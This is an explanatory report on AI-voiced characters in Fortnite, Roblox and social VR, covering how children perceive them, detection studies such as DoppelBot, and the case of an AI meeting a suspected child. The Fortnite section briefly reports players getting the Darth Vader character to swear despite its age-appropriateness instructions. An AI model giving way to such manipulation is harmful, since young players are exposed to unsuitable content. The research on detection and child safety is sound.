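# AI characters among children in games and social VR: making their nature clear and responding to a suspected minor

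## How AI characters came to share virtual worlds with children

A virtual world is a computer-generated place that many people enter at once over the internet to play, build things or talk. Each person appears there as a figure called an avatar. Game makers call the figures that no person controls, such as shopkeepers, guards and monsters, non-player characters (NPCs). For most of the history of games, writers scripted every line an NPC could speak. Some NPCs now hold unscripted conversations aloud, because a generative AI model (a program that produces new text, sound or images from patterns in its training data) makes up their lines as the player talks. An AI character is any figure in a virtual world whose speech or actions come from such a model.

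Many of the people who meet these characters are minors (under 18). Some meet them on an ordinary screen, in Epic Games' shooting and building game Fortnite, for example, or on Roblox, a platform where users make games and play each other's. Others use a headset to enter social VR, a shared virtual space where people meet as avatars and usually talk by live voice. Fiani, Saeghe and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Perspectives of Social VR-Aware Non-Parent Adults and Parents*, point out that a headset cuts the wearer off from the room and, by default, doesn't show bystanders what the wearer sees. A parent in the same room may therefore not know who the child is talking to.

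### Who or what controls a figure

The controller of a figure is whoever or whatever decides what it says and does. There are four kinds:

- **A person.** A player steers the avatar and speaks through a microphone.
- **A fixed script.** Fortnite still offers this older method to people who build their own game areas, which it calls islands. As Epic Games' *Using the Conversation Device in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains, the NPC's words appear in a speech box with response buttons beside it. A player who wants to ask something else has no button for it.
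- **A generative model.** The builder describes the character, and the model composes what it says.
- **A mixture.** Ordinary game code may make an NPC walk and fight while a model supplies its speech. A person might also steer an avatar and leave the talking to a model, or hand the whole figure over to one during a break.

In practice, most AI characters are mixtures of some kind, and who or what controls a character can change mid-conversation without any visible sign.

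A character's appearance doesn't reliably show whether a person or an AI controls it. Each of the 36 ready-made AI characters in Fortnite matches an outfit that human players can put on their avatars. One is Peely, a walking banana. If a child sees two identical Peelys, a person may be controlling one and a language model the other.

### How a voiced AI character works

Epic Games calls its tool for making AI characters "conversations" and has documented it in enough detail to follow a single exchange from start to finish. In an example from *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), a player has to reach a certain level and then persuade an NPC that they deserve to enter a castle.

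Before players meet an AI character, its builder writes a persona, a set of instructions and facts in plain English covering who the character is, what it knows and how it talks. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* suggests a grumpy cat convinced that aliens took its owner, and a scared carrot hiding from bunny bandits. A child is unlikely to mistake either for another player. The fortune teller in Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* is easier to mistake for one, because her persona gives the model a human life story and instructs it to play the part. She is a woman in her forties who grew up in the desert, and she recites a haiku about the desert if it comes up.

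Voice chat must be on for the microphone to pick up a player's speech, according to Epic Games' *Designing a Conversation in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*. The overview of personas describes converting the audio to text for the model, while the April 2026 announcement describes the model processing the audio itself. This difference has some bearing on children because a transcript preserves what a player said but loses the pitch of the voice, whereas a model that processes audio could in principle respond to both.

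A large language model (LLM) then writes the reply by predicting one small unit of text, called a token, after another. Its input includes the persona, the player's words and any facts about the game that the builder passes along, such as the player's level. Builders can change these instructions during play, for example to tell the gatekeeper that the player has just won a match. Epic adds what it calls safety layers to keep answers within its rules. If a player talks about self-harm, for example, the character is supposed to direct them to professional help.

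A second AI system turns the finished text into speech in the character's voice. The player hears the answer after a short delay if the system is slow. When Epic first let builders try the tool, it warned them that responses were slower than it expected them to be in the final release.

For a conversation with an AI character to open a gate in the game, the builder defines a structured output, a value in a fixed format that the model fills in alongside its spoken reply. This might be a field called "worthy" that can be true or false. Ordinary game code reads the value and opens the gate if it is true. The same mechanism can change a mission's status or end a game, so what a child says to an AI character may have consequences beyond the conversation.

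The character can refer to earlier events in a session, but Fortnite clears the conversation from memory after each round. A child who comes back the next day meets the same personality, with no record of her. Epic chose this design, and other virtual worlds could choose differently.

A character's account of itself comes from its persona, as a small bug showed. Before the July 2026 release, Epic Games warned builders on its developer forum that the character Red Ruin Joni would introduce herself as "Helsie Midnight". Her persona contained the wrong name, and the model had no other information about her identity to check it against. Epic had locked the persona, so builders could not correct it and had to wait for a fix planned for 20 August.

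### Fortnite from Darth Vader to conversations

Darth Vader, the villain of *Star Wars*, was the first Fortnite character to use this technology. Epic introduced him on 16 May 2025 with *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), a post that told players he would answer using "conversational AI". He appeared in Battle Royale, the mode in which players fight until one side is left. The team of the first player to recruit him could take turns talking to him by pressing a special button. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his lines, and a model from the speech company ElevenLabs produced the audio in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader in the films and had died the year before. Jones's estate had agreed to the use of his voice.

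Vader had access to information about the match. VideoGamer's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite* (2025) lists squad members' names and weapons, nearby loot, the distance to the storm that closes in on players, and descriptions of what players were wearing. Epic had also given him standing instructions to keep the conversation suitable for the players' ages. Players still got him to swear almost at once, as GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* reported, and Epic said it released a correction within 30 minutes.

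According to WDWNT's *Epic Games Adds Darth Vader Coversational AI Feature to Fortnite* (2025), players under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if that was higher, saw a prompt in the game to ask a parent for permission to talk to Darth Vader. Epic has kept this approach. Epic Games' *Parental Controls* describes a setting that lets parents decide whether their child may speak or write to AI features, including AI characters in Fortnite.

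Vader was a single character that Epic controlled directly. On 16 April 2026 Epic opened the technology to the people who build islands, releasing conversations as an experimental feature. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the language model, and ElevenLabs again supplied the voices. Builders could try out characters but could not yet publish islands that contained them. Three months later, in *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026), Epic gave the date for publication and announced voices for the 36 ready-made characters, developed from recordings of professional actors who had agreed to this use. Epic Games' *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* confirm that conversations left the experimental stage and that builders can now publish islands with AI characters. Epic locked the voices and personalities of 17 ready-made characters, but builders can rewrite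 most of the others or invent their own.

The models have also changed. Epic states in its current guide, *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, that it runs the language models itself and uses ElevenLabs V4 Turbo for the voices. It does not name the language models. Characters respond only in English. Epic does not store players' audio, and it receives a text log of an exchange only when a player reports the character.

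It is harder to establish whether players see a notice that a character is AI. Epic Games provides a default on-screen display, including an icon for the character, that lets players "identify persona-based NPCs", see how to start talking and recognise when a conversation is under way. Epic does not give the display's wording, and a child might take the icon to mean only that they can talk to the character, not that it is AI. Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?* shows that the words "Conversational AI" appear several taps into the game's menu for reporting a problem. The experimental version also had a watermark, but it appeared in the editing program and marked a project as unpublished, so it did not help players identify an AI character. The rule on conversations in Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) does not explicitly require builders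 to announce that a character is AI.

### How many children are there

Roblox has published the most useful numbers. Around the start of 2026, it began requiring anyone who wanted to chat to pass an age check, using facial age estimation or an identity document. Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026) reported that 45% of its 144 million daily users had completed the check, and 35% of those were under 13. That is about 23 million children under 13 each day among checked users alone. PPC Land's *Roblox's ad platform hits 90% completion rates* puts another 38% of checked users in the next age band. Roblox's *Q2 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported that adults made up 27% of checked daily users by the second quarter, so the other 73% were minors.

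These percentages can't be applied directly to everyone on Roblox, because the people checked were those who wanted to chat, and facial age estimates carry an error. Still, Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* said the checks revealed a younger user base than users' own statements had. The number of daily users also varies. *Roblox Hits 123M Q2 Users, Struggles To Engage Young Players* (MediaPost, 2026) reported 123 million in the second quarter of 2026, and *A massive AI experiment is playing out in video games* (Olson, 2026) gave 138 million for November. Olson also reports that builders used AI tools to make 80 of Roblox's top 100 games in October, but a game made with AI tools need not contain AI characters.

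Finer detail is scarce. In August 2026, US senators Hawley and Durbin (2026), in *Letter to Roblox*, asked the company for usage figures for each year of age from 5 to 17, and for the share of accounts at each age on which parents had turned on supervision.

The evidence that young children play Fortnite is indirect. The game is rated Teen in the United States, which means 13 and over, and Epic does not accept islands made mainly for children under 13. Yet its parental controls let children under 10 chat only with friends and set a looser limit for those under 13, which suggests that Epic expects some children under 10 to play.

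Social VR has the weakest data on how many users are children. Most platforms recommend a minimum age of 13, but Fiani and colleagues describe social VR as widely used by teenagers and children. They draw partly on earlier researchers who observed AltspaceVR, Rec Room and VRChat for more than 80 hours and recorded minors interacting with each other and with adults. In a separate set of 30 interviews, adults complained of screaming children and worried about what those children were hearing. None of that work measured how many minors were present or how often they came. Fiani and colleagues questioned 149 adults, 79 of them parents, whom they recruited from VR forums and social media. Although these adults are well placed to describe encounters with children, their answers can't establish what share of users are children.

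### Mia and Robin

In an invented example, nine-year-old Mia is using her nineteen-year-old brother's account in a shared world with live voice. She does not know anyone there. An AI character called Robin walks over, says hello and offers to help her build a treehouse. The company that runs the world put Robin there so that newcomers would have somebody to play with. Robin has an ordinary outfit and a name above its head, just like the players. It is friendly, laughs at her jokes and remembers what she said five minutes ago about her dog.

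This is a harder case than Darth Vader. Mia would have known Vader from the films, and she would have had to press a special button to talk to him. Robin has no button or icon, and Mia hasn't learned what it is from a film. The prompt for parental permission doesn't appear either, because the account belongs to an adult. But Mia sounds like a nine-year-old, and she mentions her teacher, her bedtime and the tooth she lost this morning.

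Mia might work out what Robin is from the way Robin talks or moves, learn it from a sign, or ask.

The other question is what Robin should do if it suspects that she is a child. "Suspect" here means only that the information Robin has received makes it likely that the user, whose account gives her age as nineteen, is really a young child. Robin could carry on as before, change how it talks, ask her how old she is, bring in an adult or end the conversation. It might also be wrong, since some adults have high voices and some university students talk about their teachers.

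## What children understand an AI character to be

If Mia finds out that Robin is an AI character, she may still thank it, tell it about her dog and worry that she has hurt its feelings. Studies of children with smart speakers, robots and chatbots suggest that this would be quite ordinary. They also give reason to distinguish between knowing that something is a machine, believing that it has a mind or feelings, and treating it socially as a person. Psychologists use the word anthropomorphism for attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that isn't human. Strictly, the word covers only the belief, but researchers often infer it from friendly behaviour, and the two don't always go together.

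### Knowing that it is a machine and treating it as somebody

Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, gave a questionnaire to 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish primary schools. It asked about smart speakers, voice-controlled devices such as Amazon's Alexa, which 92% of the children had at home. When the children had to say what kind of thing a smart speaker is, 82% chose artificial intelligence, 15% an object and 1% a human. They were much less certain about what it could feel or do, as these percentages show:

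| Question about the smart speaker | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have feelings? | 28 | 37 | 35 |
| Can it feel offended? | 23 | 50 | 27 |
| Does it have friends? | 22 | 42 | 36 |
| Can it think for itself? | 29 | 39 | 32 |
| Can it make decisions? | 33 | 40 | 27 |
| Does it choose to do things? | 13 | 32 | 55 |

"Maybe" was the most common answer to every question except the last. Andries and Robertson also interviewed 28 children in small groups. Some who were unsure whether the device had feelings thought it better to act as if it did, in case there was "someone inside" who could take offence. This is a mistake with a kitchen speaker but a reasonable precaution in a shared virtual world, where many of the figures are controlled by people.

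The children in a more recent study knew that AI was writing to them. Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Lilo*, built an imitation of a WhatsApp group chat in which two AI characters, Sagi and Reut, argue about a boys-only birthday party. An experimenter told 28 Israeli children aged 9 to 11 that the characters were AI, then asked them to imagine the two as their friends and join in. The researchers analysed 17 of the interviews that followed. Most of these children said the characters sounded like real children, and most put the characters' ages within a year of their own. One girl thought Reut wanted attention. Another said she had "helped someone on WhatsApp, at least someone who isn't real".

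That girl knew Reut was an AI and still counted what Reut had done as help. Knowing the characters were AI made several children feel free to try out messages they wouldn't risk with classmates, because an AI wouldn't hold a clumsy remark against them a week later. Not everyone found the characters convincing. One boy said they were too stubborn, since he can usually change his real friends' minds. A girl noticed that none of the characters commented when she used the word "empathetic", whereas real children would have told her it sounded grown-up.

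Some of the friendliness may have come from the instruction to imagine friends, and the study had no comparison group. The children already knew they were dealing with an AI, so their remarks can't show whether they would have recognised it unaided.

A child's politeness to an AI character doesn't reveal much about what the child believes it is, either. In *Empathy or Utility*, researchers randomly assigned 80 children aged 4 to 8 a human or an AI partner for a storytelling activity, then asked how one should treat that partner and why. The children thought they should treat both kinds of partner morally. Their reason was empathy with the person's needs and feelings when the partner was human, but they had different motives when it was an AI. So Mia's politeness to Robin doesn't by itself mean she thinks Robin can be hurt.

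### Why a machine can seem like somebody

In 2007 Epley and colleagues proposed that three psychological factors lead people to anthropomorphise. Jayathilake and Ma (2026) use this theory to organise their review, *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*. The virtual-world examples below are invented.

The first factor is elicited agent knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they draw on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar. Robin walks up to Mia, turns to face her and uses the word "I". The closest thing in Mia's experience is another child, so she will probably think of Robin as one until something gives her a reason not to.

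Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict what something will do. Suppose Robin stops answering in the middle of building the treehouse because the connection to the model has failed, and Mia doesn't know this. If she decides that Robin is sulking, she has an explanation for the silence and can try apologising.

The remaining factor, sociality motivation, is the need for company. People who lack human contact are more likely to find company in things that aren't human. Mia doesn't know anyone in this world, and Robin is the one who came over to say hello. If two of her school friends were online, she might hardly notice Robin.

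Two of these factors depend on the situation as much as on the child, so the theory predicts that the same nine-year-old will see more of a person in Robin when she is lonely or puzzled than when she is neither. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) makes the related point that anyone may perceive a mind in an AI in one context and deny it in another. It adds that direct questions about an AI's mind can give different results from indirect tests.

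### Thirty-five studies of children and chatbots

Jayathilake and Ma searched three databases for studies published between 2022 and August 2025. They kept those that reported original data on children under 18 using a chatbot built on a named language model. Of the 178 articles they assessed in full, 35 qualified. They then grouped the reports of researchers, children and parents by theme and compared the themes with the three-factor theory.

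Four features of chatbots encouraged anthropomorphism. One was a human-like persona, described in 19 studies, which could involve a life story, a voice with a gender or accent, or simply the word "I". Another, described in 16 studies, was supportive companionship, such as a chatbot that introduced itself as a friend and responded with sympathy. A third, described in 14, was help adjusted to what the child could do. Jayathilake and Ma match the persona to elicited agent knowledge, companionship to sociality, and adjusted help to effectance.

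The other feature doesn't fit the theory as well. In ten studies, children anthropomorphised characters that looked nothing like people, including an emu, a penguin, a tree and a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation alone may be enough to make children do this, whatever the character looks like. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because some of these characters also had cartoon faces or movements that matched their speech. But a non-human appearance doesn't seem to prevent anthropomorphism, so giving an AI character the body of an animal or object may do little to stop a child from attributing human qualities to it.

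The review also groups children's responses under five headings:

- In 20 studies children formed some kind of relationship with the chatbot, as a friend, teacher, playmate or parent figure.
- In 12 they explained breakdowns in human terms. A silent chatbot was hungry, tired, scared or even dead.
- In 12 they responded to it in conflicting ways. The review found politeness and gratitude at all ages, and deliberate abuse in a single study of adolescents.
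- In 10 they tested how far the relationship went, by sharing secrets, asking about its favourite things or checking whether it remembered them.
- In 8 they showed what Jayathilake and Ma call "dual consciousness".

Dual consciousness means holding two views of a chatbot at once. In the review's example, a child correctly says that humans programmed the chatbot and then asks whether it feels happy. Jayathilake and Ma compare this to suspending disbelief at the theatre, where the audience cares about a character it knows to be invented, and don't regard it as confusion.

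That comparison probably suits some children better than others. A child might ask a chatbot its favourite colour as a game, out of politeness, to see what it will answer, or because she thinks it has one. The Scottish children weren't playing along when they filled in a questionnaire at school, yet 65% of them answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked whether a smart speaker has feelings. Many children may be unsure whether an AI has feelings, rather than pretending that it does.

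The numbers in the review count studies, not how many children responded in a given way or how strongly. Only three of the 35 studies were purely quantitative, and most lasted one session or a few short ones. 28 used OpenAI's GPT models, and more than half came from the United States. The review is therefore good evidence that these responses occur, but weak evidence about how common or lasting they are.

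### What kind of mind

Whether a child thinks Robin has a mind is better asked as two questions, because psychologists often separate agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to sense and feel. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people generally credit AI systems with some of both, but more agency than experience. These judgements change easily. In one study the paper describes, people rated ChatGPT higher on both after seeing just three short prompts and its replies.

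Children show a similar pattern. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children thought an AI called SmartBot and a woman called Ms. Shelby were about equally able to think for themselves and make decisions, but they thought Ms. Shelby was much more able to experience things. The same article cites an earlier study in which children aged 4 to 8 made the same distinction between a smart speaker and a person in the room. What an AI says may also matter. Elbaum and colleagues report that *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) linked AI-generated speech to children's views on whether an AI can feel emotions or sensations.

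In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) studied a character closer to the AI characters in Fortnite. Fluffo was an animated red panda on a screen. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote its lines, and a researcher checked each one before a synthetic voice read it out. Each of 23 children aged 5 and 6 told stories with Fluffo, with a parent, and finally with both, for up to ten minutes each time. An interviewer then asked yes/no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do, in groups of five, with each group scored from 0 to 5.

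The children rated Fluffo, the panda, below their parents on every measure. The gap was smallest for knowing and learning (4.44 against 4.85) and widest for emotions (3.57 against 4.86). Fluffo scored 4.00 for seeing and hearing, against 4.95 for parents, and 3.71 for imagination, against 4.57. The children were asked yes/no questions, so they could not answer "maybe", which was the Scottish children's most common answer. The scores may therefore overstate how sure the children rating Fluffo were.

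The children also wore a cap that uses near-infrared light to track oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface, a sign of brain activity. Kim and colleagues focused on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps people work out what others know or intend. In the 18 children with usable recordings, those who credited Fluffo with more ability to see and hear had more activity on the right side of this area when alone with it (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). The relation reversed when a parent joined in (−0.66), and there was no relation when the children were with only the parent.

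Kim and colleagues suggest that children work harder to guess what Fluffo is thinking when they believe it can perceive them, and that a parent's explanations make this guessing easier. Familiarity could also account for part of the change, because the session with both partners always came last. Children with more activity when alone with Fluffo tended to report feeling more scared. This result is less certain, because the researchers asked about mood only once, after all three sessions, and didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. Most of the children reported little or no fear.

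In the same study, children who saw more of a mind in Fluffo didn't take more turns talking to it and weren't more likely to choose it as a partner for next time. With so few children, the study could have missed a modest link, but its results don't support the idea that a child who talks a lot to an AI character must believe it has a mind.

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, took a different approach and told children what kind of mind a robot had. Across three studies, 287 American children aged 6 to 9 saw pictures of humanoid robots that were identical except for their colour. An experimenter said that one could think, remember and choose, another could feel happiness, sadness and love, another could feel hunger, pain and tiredness, and another could do none of this. The second study, with 96 children, also spelled out what each robot couldn't do and checked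 that the children had understood. Its average ratings, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"), were:

| What the robot could do | Like me | Want as a friend | Nice | Smart | Want to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 1.32 | 2.03 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.02 |
| Feel emotions | 1.46 | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.51 | 1.62 |
| Feel its body | 1.40 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| None of these | 0.52 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

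The children saw the robot as more like themselves when they were told it had a mind of any kind. Their ratings were 0.83 to 0.95 standard deviations higher than for the mindless robot, which psychologists would call a large difference. Yet children who had heard that the robot couldn't think or feel anything (bottom row) still thought it fairly nice, on average, and had some wish to be its friend.

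The third study tested whether children trusted a thinking robot or an emotional one. Some children heard the two robots give different names for an unfamiliar object and chose which to believe. Others chose which robot's example to follow in sharing toys, stickers and cookies. The odds of choosing the thinking robot were about two and a half times as high for names as for sharing. At least for facts, then, children's trust in a robot depends on what kind of mind it has, not just on whether it has one.

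Builders of AI characters supply similar descriptions when they write personas. Fortnite's fortune teller, for example, has a childhood in the desert, which implies a human life. But in these experiments an adult described the robots, and the children had good reason to believe the adult. The experiments don't show whether children would believe a character's own account of its feelings as readily.

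### Four, eight and thirteen

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that children's thinking develops in stages, and Jayathilake and Ma use three of them. In the preoperational stage (about 2 to 7), children readily see life and intention in things. In the concrete operational stage (about 7 to 11), they reason logically about things they can see and handle. In the formal operational stage (from about 12), they can reason abstractly. Jayathilake and Ma also describe a proposal by Hong and colleagues that understanding of AI follows a similar path, with users first treating an AI as a companion, then understanding what it is useful for, and eventually reasoning about how it works.

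An earlier study described in *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022) found that most 5- and 6-year-olds considered voice assistants alive, friendly and intelligent. Fluffo's high scores came from the same age group. There is little evidence about 4-year-olds, because the studies here that include them group them with children up to age 8 or older. *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models* (2024) describes a survey by Brink and colleagues of more than 240 people aged 3 to 18. Children under 9, unlike adults, didn't find even very human-looking robots particularly creepy, so they may lack a warning sign that older people have.

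Around age 7 or 8, children begin to treat different kinds of mind differently. In experiments by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, children from about age 7 rated an emotional robot nicer than a thinking one, and the thinking robot smarter than the emotional one. From about 7½, they preferred the thinking robot's word for an object. An 8-year-old who hears that Robin "knows lots of things but can't feel sad" is thus more likely than a 6-year-old to draw separate conclusions from what Robin knows and what Robin can't feel.

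Most of what is known about children by age 13 comes from interviews and observation. The review found that adolescents can recognise a chatbot's standard disclaimers about being an AI, but so could some children under 12. It found romantic attachment and deliberate manipulation only among adolescents, and both findings come from one study. Earlier research summarised by Andries and Robertson found that older children are less inclined to think voice assistants have social and emotional qualities. Older children can evidently still become attached, although the attachment may take a different form.

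The way the review assigned ages weakens the neat version of the stage account. If a study included children from several stages, Jayathilake and Ma counted it under all of them, and many studies didn't report ages in detail. A remark by one 11-year-old could therefore count as evidence about 6-year-olds. They also write that dual consciousness is largely absent in the preoperational stage, but their table lists two of the four forms there.

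Differences between children of the same age are a bigger problem. Among 5- and 6-year-olds, scores for Fluffo's emotions covered the full scale, from 0 to 5. In Scotland, the youngest and oldest children, aged 8 and 11, most often answered "no" to the question about feelings (about 40%), while 9- and 10-year-olds mostly said "maybe". In one interview group from the last year of primary school, a boy said that Alexa has no feelings to hurt, and another said of his Google speaker, "he's very special to me". The SmartBot study found no link between age and how much agency or experience children saw in the AI.

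Even where age has an effect, it can be small compared with this variation. In the second robot study, the wish to befriend the robots fell by about a fifth of a point per year of age, but answers about any one robot typically differed from the average by about one point. A child's age therefore gives a designer only a weak indication of how that child will respond.

Experience with the technology may also explain some of the differences in children's understanding. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A child-robot theater afterschool program*, followed 21 children aged 6 to 10 through nine weeks of drawing, dancing and acting with robots, during which the children could program some of the robots' speech and movements. By the end, they had a more realistic idea of what robots can sense and do. The study only compared the same children before and after the programme, so other things they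 learned that autumn may explain some or all of the change.

### From chatbots and robots to virtual worlds

Alexa is a speaker, Sagi and Reut were text on a phone, and Fluffo was a face on a laboratory screen. None of them appeared in a virtual world alongside avatars. The effects of conversation seem the most likely to carry over to virtual worlds, since AI characters there use the same kind of language model and often have a similarly human-like persona.

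Giving an AI character a body in a shared world could strengthen some of these effects. Fluffo saw nothing and received the children's words as text, but they still gave it 4 out of 5 for seeing and hearing. An AI character in a game can respond to a player's position or clothes, as Darth Vader could in Fortnite. A child who thinks such a character notices her would be partly right, and might then credit it with much more. The storytelling study doesn't show how much more, because it didn't compare Fluffo with a less lifelike version.

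A shared world could also remove some of the signs children use to tell an AI from a person. Andries and Robertson describe research by Festerling and Siraj with 27 German children aged 6 to 10, who saw a voice assistant's constant readiness to answer as one difference between it and people, who can choose to ignore a question. An AI character that walks off to fight a monster or is busy with another player seems less different from a person.

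The review found that children became frustrated when a chatbot friend couldn't recall their shared history. Fortnite's AI characters lose their record of the conversation after every round. A child might conclude that the character is a machine, or that it didn't like her enough to remember. Studies in which children meet a character only once can't show which explanation children prefer, or what happens if they meet the same character every day for a year.

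The largest difference is that the children in these studies generally knew, or could easily see, that they were dealing with a device or an AI. The 82% of Scottish children who classified a smart speaker correctly could see that it was a plastic box. Mia sees only a figure that looks like all the others, so she might take Robin for a child. Or, having learned that some figures are AI, she might take a real child for one and tell him things she thinks nobody will hear.

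## Whether children can recognise an AI character unaided

If nobody has told Mia what Robin is, she can still try to work it out from cues. A cue is a feature that helps someone guess who or what controls a figure, though nobody put it there for that purpose, such as a pause before each answer or a phrase no nine-year-old would use. Detection means working out who or what controls a figure from cues alone. It doesn't include reading a label or other deliberate signal, or asking Robin outright whether it is human.

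There is very little research on children doing this live. The main study used text chat, with all the children in one room.

### Three pupils and their three doubles

*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes DoppelBot, a game the researchers tried with American middle-school pupils (roughly 11 to 14) at a summer camp. Three pupils sat at laptops, unable to see each other's screens and forbidden to talk or gesture. Each typed in a name, school grade, favourite animal, hobby and fun fact. The game used these to create an AI double of each pupil, then put the three pupils and their doubles into a chat under code names such as Fish and Snake. Each double claimed to be the pupil it copied.

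Each round lasted 100 seconds. It opened with a question for everyone, such as which superpower they would choose, and then the players chatted freely. Each pupil then voted for a player they thought was AI, and a majority vote removed a player. The pupils had three rounds to remove all three AIs.

The doubles ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer models have long surpassed. Whenever a message appeared, the model decided whether to reply. If so, it drafted a reply and rewrote it in the style of the pupil's own messages. For example, "No, I am the real Carlos" might become "nah fam its me fr fr".

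On the first day, 79.3% of votes correctly named an AI. The pupils filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics before playing again on the second day. This made the doubles measurably more like them, but the share of correct votes still rose to 86.7%. Two researchers who later read the full transcripts, with no time limit, were about 92% accurate for both days.

The rise is uncertain. Its p-value was .10, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten if nothing had really changed. A second analysis, of 215 individual votes, found clearer evidence of improvement (p below .05). It allowed for differences between pupils, but not for pupils copying each other's votes within a game.

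### From grammar to the colour of the wall

At first many pupils judged by spelling and grammar. "Kids don't use grammar when typing," one explained, and some voted out classmates who wrote correctly. Pupils also noticed players who repeated themselves, replied faster than anyone could type or kept announcing their hobbies. One double used the word "fam", which one pupil hadn't heard anyone say for about three years.

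By the second day the pupils were playing more deliberately. The share of irrelevant or chaotic messages fell from 37.7% to 9.0%, while messages coordinating votes rose from 12.6% to 24.4%. Messages that exploited information unavailable to the AI rose from 3.0% to 15.4%. One pupil typed "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?", which anyone in the room could answer by looking up. The same pupil asked how many people were in the chat and found that the AI would answer six, although the pupils knew there were three. Another pupil asked for a full last name.

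These questions worked because the pupils shared a room and could check the answers. Mia is in her bedroom, and the other players could be anywhere. If Robin says its wall is blue, she can't check, and a real child might say the same. She also doesn't know how many people are supposed to be there or what anyone's surname is. Asking about something in the virtual world, such as the colour of the treehouse, may not help either, because a builder can give an AI character facts about its surroundings, as Epic did with Darth Vader.

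Trying to prove that they're human can also put children at risk. One pupil described saying personal things to show the others "that I wasn't the AI". That was fairly safe at a supervised camp, but in an open virtual world a child would be giving those details to strangers.

### How much skill the scores show

With three humans and three AIs, a player who votes at random among the other five is right 60% of the time in the first round. So 79.3% is better than guessing, but by less than if chance were 50%.

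Each pupil could also vote correctly without any skill in reading cues, by choosing the player pretending to be them. Three pupils who each voted for their own double would split the vote, so they had to agree on one. A pupil who followed a friend's advice to vote for the friend's double still scored a correct vote. The percentages therefore measure cooperation as well as detection.

The pupils also knew that AIs were present and that their task was to find them. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the pupils more suspicious than people usually are online, where people assume by default that others are human.

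The choice of model also matters. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and an AI at once, then decide which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a humanlike persona, and GPT-4o without a persona 21% of the time. AI characters in games usually have a persona, and many now run on newer models than these two.

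*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest adult comparison to DoppelBot. Seventeen people joined three-minute text chats, with four participants in each room, without knowing how many were AI. Their accuracy was 72%, but only half of the participants they judged to be human were. If the 72% counts judgements about individual participants, which best fits the other figures, they would have scored just as well by calling everyone AI. The AIs sent about 3.5 times as many messages as the people did, whereas in DoppelBot the pupils sent more than their AI doubles, so a child who learned from the Turing Hotel chats that the more talkative participant is the AI would be wrong in DoppelBot.

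*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* provides the nearest evidence for children of Mia's age. In the study, 37 children aged 6 to 10 judged whether short texts and pictures came from an AI called SmartBot or a person called Ms. Shelby. They were right 49% of the time, compared with 59% for adults. Although the researchers had told them that exactly half came from SmartBot, the children chose Ms. Shelby more often. They did worst on faces (43%). Older children did no better than younger ones, and those who used more technology at home did worse. These results give some reason to expect that Mia would take Robin for a person, but they don't predict how she would do, because the children couldn't question a picture as she could question Robin, and the AI models were old.

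### Listening for a machine

Robin talks aloud, so Mia can't judge it by its spelling, but its voice might reveal that it is an AI. The research on this tested adults or whoever chose to play an online listening game.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers talking with nine speech systems and asked 397 people to judge the recordings. Listeners took the systems for human in only 7% to 31% of trials. What the systems said made sense, but their regular rhythm, weak emotion and lack of "um"s and breaths were less convincing. Listeners also mistook people for machines in 13% of English and 30% of Chinese conversations between humans. The systems were from 2025, and the researchers had evened out the pauses, which removed a cue that Mia would have.

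Fake voices are harder to recognise from single clips. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected judgements from 1,768 people on real voices and fakes from 138 systems. Listeners caught 71.2% of the fake voices but accepted only 64.1% of the real ones. In a similar study in 2021, both figures were about 73%, so listeners had become more suspicious of real people without getting better at catching fakes. They caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial systems, a group that includes ElevenLabs, which supplies Fortnite's voices. Players improved slightly with practice, but the game told them the right answer after every clip, and Mia would not get that feedback.

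In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 listeners did worse than chance at marking fully synthetic speech. They still rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as mechanicalness and expressiveness, so people may hear a difference without recognising it as a sign of synthetic speech.

The contrast with the nine speech systems may come from the demands of conversation. Li and colleagues had speech synthesisers read scripted dialogues, and these passed as human more often than most of the systems that had to respond live. A character that sounds human reading one line may be less convincing when Mia interrupts it or tells it a joke.

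### Watching how it moves

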